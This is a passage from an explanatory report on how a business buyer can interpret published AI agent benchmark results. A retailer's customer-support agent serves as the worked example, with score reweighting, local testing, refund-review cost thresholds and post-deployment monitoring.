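On the German benchmark MÖVE, the model designed with the AI Act in mind scored highest for documentation. This is the closest indirect evidence that legal duties can improve documentation, but it comes from only one model, and a benchmark score doesn't establish that a developer has met its legal obligations.

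Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty, so a single fine would probably do less to encourage compliance than the publicity would.

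## Judging a report for one's own use

No current rule will give the retailer a failure rate for its own customers, so it has to estimate one. It can make a useful estimate with the published report, its own records and about a week of one employee's time.

### How practitioners use published results

Studies of practitioners suggest that people use published scores to shorten a list of models, then choose by trying the models themselves. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy for *More than Marketing*. A poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it adopted. One software developer said they had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark. An engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare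 two people's health.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, heard much the same from 19 people who build products on language models. Some used leaderboards to narrow the choice, but none ran a full benchmark suite on a working product. Twelve started with informal trials, 17 collected feedback from users and 15 worked with experts such as lawyers. Teams often couldn't act on what they found, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused a failure. In Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), *Measuring Agents in Production*, three quarters of the 20 teams interviewed used no formal benchmark, and teams chose models by how well they worked in the product.

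Informal testing leaves many companies unsure of their own products. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that model updates improved their product, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and seven had no explicit criteria for success.

These samples are small, and most of the participants build AI products rather than buy them. The nearest evidence on buyers is *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 18 City of Amsterdam employees about how the city selects models. Even technical staff struggled to connect a benchmark score to their own project. They also said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top-scoring model and overlook one that worked equally well and suited the city better in other ways.

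The Evaluation Cards database is meant to help such readers. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 technical and policy specialists while developing it, though none is described as a buyer. The policy specialists wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. The database therefore has a plain-language view and a research view of the same records. Where the research view lists missing settings, the plain-language view shows the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The retailer could read the plain-language view for the main caveat about each benchmark, then check the settings in the research view. Neither view includes a judgment of whether a score is good enough for a particular use, because that depends on what the user is doing and the consequences of a mistake.

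### Comparing the report with the intended use

The retailer should write down its tasks, users, tools, safeguards and the consequences of failure before reading the report. Someone who reads the report first may think only about the conditions it covers.

Suppose the developer's 500 test conversations consisted of 400 simple requests, such as tracing a parcel, and 100 complex ones, such as requesting a partial refund on a damaged order. The agent resolved 380 of the simple requests (95%) and 80 of the complex ones (80%), which gives the published average of 92%.

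| Condition | Retailer's use | Developer's test | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 30% simple, 70% complex | 80% simple, 20% complex | Reweight the score |
| Users | Write in Portuguese and attach photographs | English text only | Mark as unknown; test locally |
| Tools | Own order database and refund tool | Developer's tools, at most 20 steps | Ask how the agent handles long conversations; test locally |
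| Safeguards | Classifiers on; a person approves refunds | Classifiers on; no approval | Decide later which refunds need approval |
| Fraud | Some customers will attempt it | Excluded | Mark as unknown; ask for attack results |
| Worst failure | Refund to the wrong person | One case in 500 | Too rare to estimate; prevent it in software |
| Version | Current release | Release of 3 August 2026 | Ask what has changed |

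Something the report leaves unknown is a reason to ask or test, and doesn't by itself mean the agent will do badly. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* contains a checklist for developers that a buyer can turn into questions. Besides asking about the harness, settings and scoring, the retailer can ask which part of the benchmark the testers used, whether anyone independent has tested the same claim, and whether a dated document supports each number.

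A small customer may get only a few answers from its supplier, so it should first ask the questions it can't answer by testing. The retailer can run its own tests of performance in Portuguese, but it would struggle to measure resistance to a skilled attacker, and it can't know when the supplier plans to replace the model unless the supplier tells it.

### Reweighting the score

The retailer's customers ask mostly complex questions because they can already trace parcels on its website. To estimate how the agent would do with them, the retailer multiplies the success rate for each type of request by that type's share of its own conversations, and adds the results:

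0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 80% = 84.5%

At 10,000 conversations a week, a user would expect 800 failures based on the developer's published average of 92%, but 1,550 based on the average reweighted to the user's own mix of conversations. The published figure may still be accurate for the developer's mix.

Reweighting can also change which product scores higher. Suppose a competing agent resolves 90% of simple requests and 88% of complex ones. It scores lower than the first agent on the developer's mix, at 89.6%, but higher on the retailer's mix, at 88.6%, so it would be the better choice for the retailer.

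The reweighted estimate is less certain than the published average because it depends mostly on only 100 complex conversations. Its 95% interval runs from about 79% to 90%. The grader also passed about three conversations too many in every hundred. Correcting for this would lower the estimate to between 81% and 82% if the leniency affected both types of request equally.

The calculation also assumes that the retailer and the developer mean the same thing by "complex", and that the agent handles each type of request equally well in both settings. If the developer counted every refund as complex but the retailer counts only disputed ones, the weights are wrong. The retailer should ask the developer for its definition and have two employees sort the same 50 conversations to see whether they agree. If a report gives only an overall average, the retailer can't reweight it, so success rates and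 counts for each type of request are among the first things to ask for.

### Running a local test

The retailer should test the complete product it plans to use, because the software around a model can affect the results considerably. Lu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 94 tasks taken from real companies' work. The model scored 64.4 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex.

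They also describe how to turn a company's needs into a test. The evaluators find out what the business wants, identify requirements that nobody has written down, turn them into tasks with scoring rules, and revise the tasks after trying them. Identifying the unwritten requirements matters for the retailer because experienced staff follow many of them. They may know, for example, to offer a replacement before a refund when the customer needs the item for a birthday.

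For its test, the retailer draws 60 simple and 140 complex conversations at random from recent Portuguese records, including photographs. An employee plays each customer and reveals a detail only when the original customer did. The agent works with a copy of the payment system, so no money moves. Graders check in that copy whether the agent issued a refund. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) similarly advises organisations to grade from machine-readable records and never from the agent's own account of its work.

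The retailer sets its minimum acceptable score before the test so that the result can't influence it. Its support staff can take over at most 2,500 unresolved conversations a week, so the agent must resolve at least 75% of all conversations.

The agent resolves 57 of the simple conversations and 113 of the complex ones, or 170 of 200 (85%). The 95% interval is about 79% to 89%, which rules out the published 92% as a forecast for this retailer. The interval includes both the reweighted estimate of 84.5% and the estimate of 81% to 82% that allows for the lenient grader, and the test is too small to show which is more accurate.

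The agreement is some evidence that Portuguese and photographs don't lower the score, but they may have done so while the retailer's better order database raised it. For complex requests alone, the true rate could be from about 73% to 86%.

The whole interval lies above 75%, so the agent passes. The retailer should still plan for roughly 1,100 to 2,100 unresolved conversations a week, not the 800 expected from the published score. If its staff could handle only 2,000, the limit would be 80%, and the same result would be inconclusive. The retailer could then test more conversations or start by using the agent for only part of its traffic.

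Choosing between two agents takes a larger test than checking one against a limit. *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimates that separate tests of 100 tasks each can reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more. With 200 tasks each, that falls to about 12. Testing both agents on the same conversations usually makes smaller differences detectable, as does replacing conversations that every agent passes or every agent fails. But if the retailer fills the test with conversations that only some agents pass, the score will no longer estimate an agent's ordinary success rate, so the retailer should keep a random sample for that purpose.

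### Whether the agent may issue refunds alone

An overall score of 85% isn't enough to decide whether the agent should control money. Suppose it issued 100 refunds during the test and four were wrong, either because the amount was too high or because the policy didn't allow a refund. The rate of wrong refunds is then 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 9.8%.

Checking a refund takes an employee three minutes and costs €1.50. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong refunds, the average saving from reviewing one refund is

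rate of wrong refunds × 0.9 × amount lost on a wrong refund

Review pays for itself when that saving exceeds €1.50. The table is based on the assumptions that the full amount of a wrong refund is lost and that mistakes are equally common for refunds of every size.

| Refund | Average value | Saving if 1.6% are wrong | Saving if 4% are wrong | Saving if 9.8% are wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
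| Under €20 | €12 | €0.17 | €0.43 | €1.06 | Agent issues it alone |
| €20 to €100 | €50 | €0.72 | €1.80 | €4.41 | Review for now |
| Over €100 | €160 | €2.30 | €5.76 | €14.11 | Always review |

The retailer can decide whether to review small and large refunds despite the wide interval, because the same choice is best at both ends of it. For medium refunds, the choice depends on the true error rate, since review saves money only if more than about 3.3% are wrong. Reviewing them will also help the retailer estimate that rate more precisely. If employees find 15 wrong refunds in the next 1,000 medium ones, the true rate is probably below 2.7%, even after allowing for those they miss, and the retailer could stop reviewing them.

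The software should apply these limits by amount, rather than rely on the agent to ask for help when it is unsure. In their comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University warn that most agents can't predict which tasks they will get wrong, so they can't be trusted to ask for help with the right ones. The software should also send money only to the original payment method. None of the refunds in the test went to the wrong person, but 100 refunds are too few to rule out such errors at a rate of nearly 3%.

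Small automatic refunds may attract fraud, and the test covered only honest customers. The retailer could limit the loss by allowing each account one unreviewed refund a month, and it would not need to estimate how often fraud attempts succeed.

An employee who approves hundreds of correct refunds a day may stop reading them, so the retailer should occasionally insert wrong ones and measure what share the reviewers catch. Review also can't help a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused, because the refusal never reaches a reviewer. Those customers need an easy way to contact a person.

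### When a local test costs too much

At ten minutes each, playing and grading 200 conversations takes about 33 hours. That is little for a company with 10,000 conversations a week but a lot for a shop with 50. Testing can be burdensome for large firms too. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a regulated firm may have to complete security checks, supplier checks and data agreements before testing a model internally. It proposes sorting public benchmarks by the kind of financial work they relate to and giving more weight to those that still separate the best models from one another. The result is a first screen and doesn't replace internal evaluation.

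Sector-specific testing can go further because it can use the sector's language and priorities. Samson and colleagues published a free comparison of more than 30 models for Dutch public bodies. It covers factual accuracy, honesty about gaps in knowledge, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. It gives ratings from 1 to 5 instead of raw scores for factual accuracy and honesty. A small municipality can use the comparison to rule out unsuitable models without running any tests itself.

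The comparison also shows the limits of shared testing. Some of its accuracy tests use machine-translated questions, and it doesn't test how well a model answers from a municipality's own documents, although Amsterdam's advisers wanted it to. People may also disagree about what to measure. The advisers rated inclusion highest, but the 429 users of the city's chatbot who answered a survey cared far more about quality and accuracy.

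Shops that use the same support agent could contribute 20 conversations each and soon have several hundred. The shared results are most useful when they give the success rate and the number of conversations for each type of request, because each shop can then weight the types to match its own requests. Shops with the same order software would benefit most, since the test would also cover much of their harness.

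A very small test is still worth running. If a setup mistake makes the agent fail one conversation in ten, a test of 30 conversations has about a 96% chance of including at least one such failure. The test can't measure the success rate precisely, since 27 successes in 30 give an interval of about 74% to 97%. After the test, the shop can have the agent draft replies for an employee to correct and send. The corrections also serve as a local test, with little extra work, and customers don't see the mistakes the employee catches.

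### Monitoring after adoption

A test before adoption can't show how well the agent will work after customers, policies or software change. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the main US government document on this problem. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works, whether the service stays available, how people interact with the system, security, legal compliance, and wider effects on society.

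The document records unsolved problems and doesn't recommend a threshold or schedule, but workshop participants wanted users to establish a baseline and decide how large a departure from it should trigger action. The local test gives the retailer a baseline of 85%. Suppose employees grade 100 random conversations each week and investigate if fewer than 78 succeed. If nothing has changed, chance will cause about one false alarm a year. If the true success rate falls to 75%, the check has about a 70% chance of catching it in the first week and more than 90% within two. A fall to 82% would usually go unnoticed for much longer, so the retailer should also combine several weeks of results.

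Some of the problems Rao and colleagues describe affect even this simple check. The retailer may find out late, or never, whether an answer was correct. A conversation may look resolved until the customer writes again two weeks later because the money never arrived. The retailer should therefore recheck part of each sample after 30 days. Customer surveys are a poor substitute for grading, because most people ignore them and unhappy customers are more likely to reply.

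Monitoring also costs money and requires people who know what to look for. One workshop participant said it is often unclear what to do when someone finds an anomaly. The retailer can settle that in advance by writing down who may switch off automatic refunds, and returning all refunds to human approval whenever the weekly check fails.

The retailer should repeat the local test before accepting a new model, and after any important change to the tools, instructions, safeguards or refund policy. Pan and colleagues found that new models can break an agent's existing workflow, and that some teams keep older models running for this reason. The retailer should ask its supplier to keep the old version available until the new one has passed. It should also add recent conversations to the test, since the old ones gradually stop resembling what customers ask.

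The success rate can fall even though the agent hasn't changed. If complex requests rise from 70% to 85% of conversations after Christmas, the expected rate drops from 84.5% to about 82%. The retailer should compare results for each type of request before it concludes that the model has got worse. It may just need more support staff in January.
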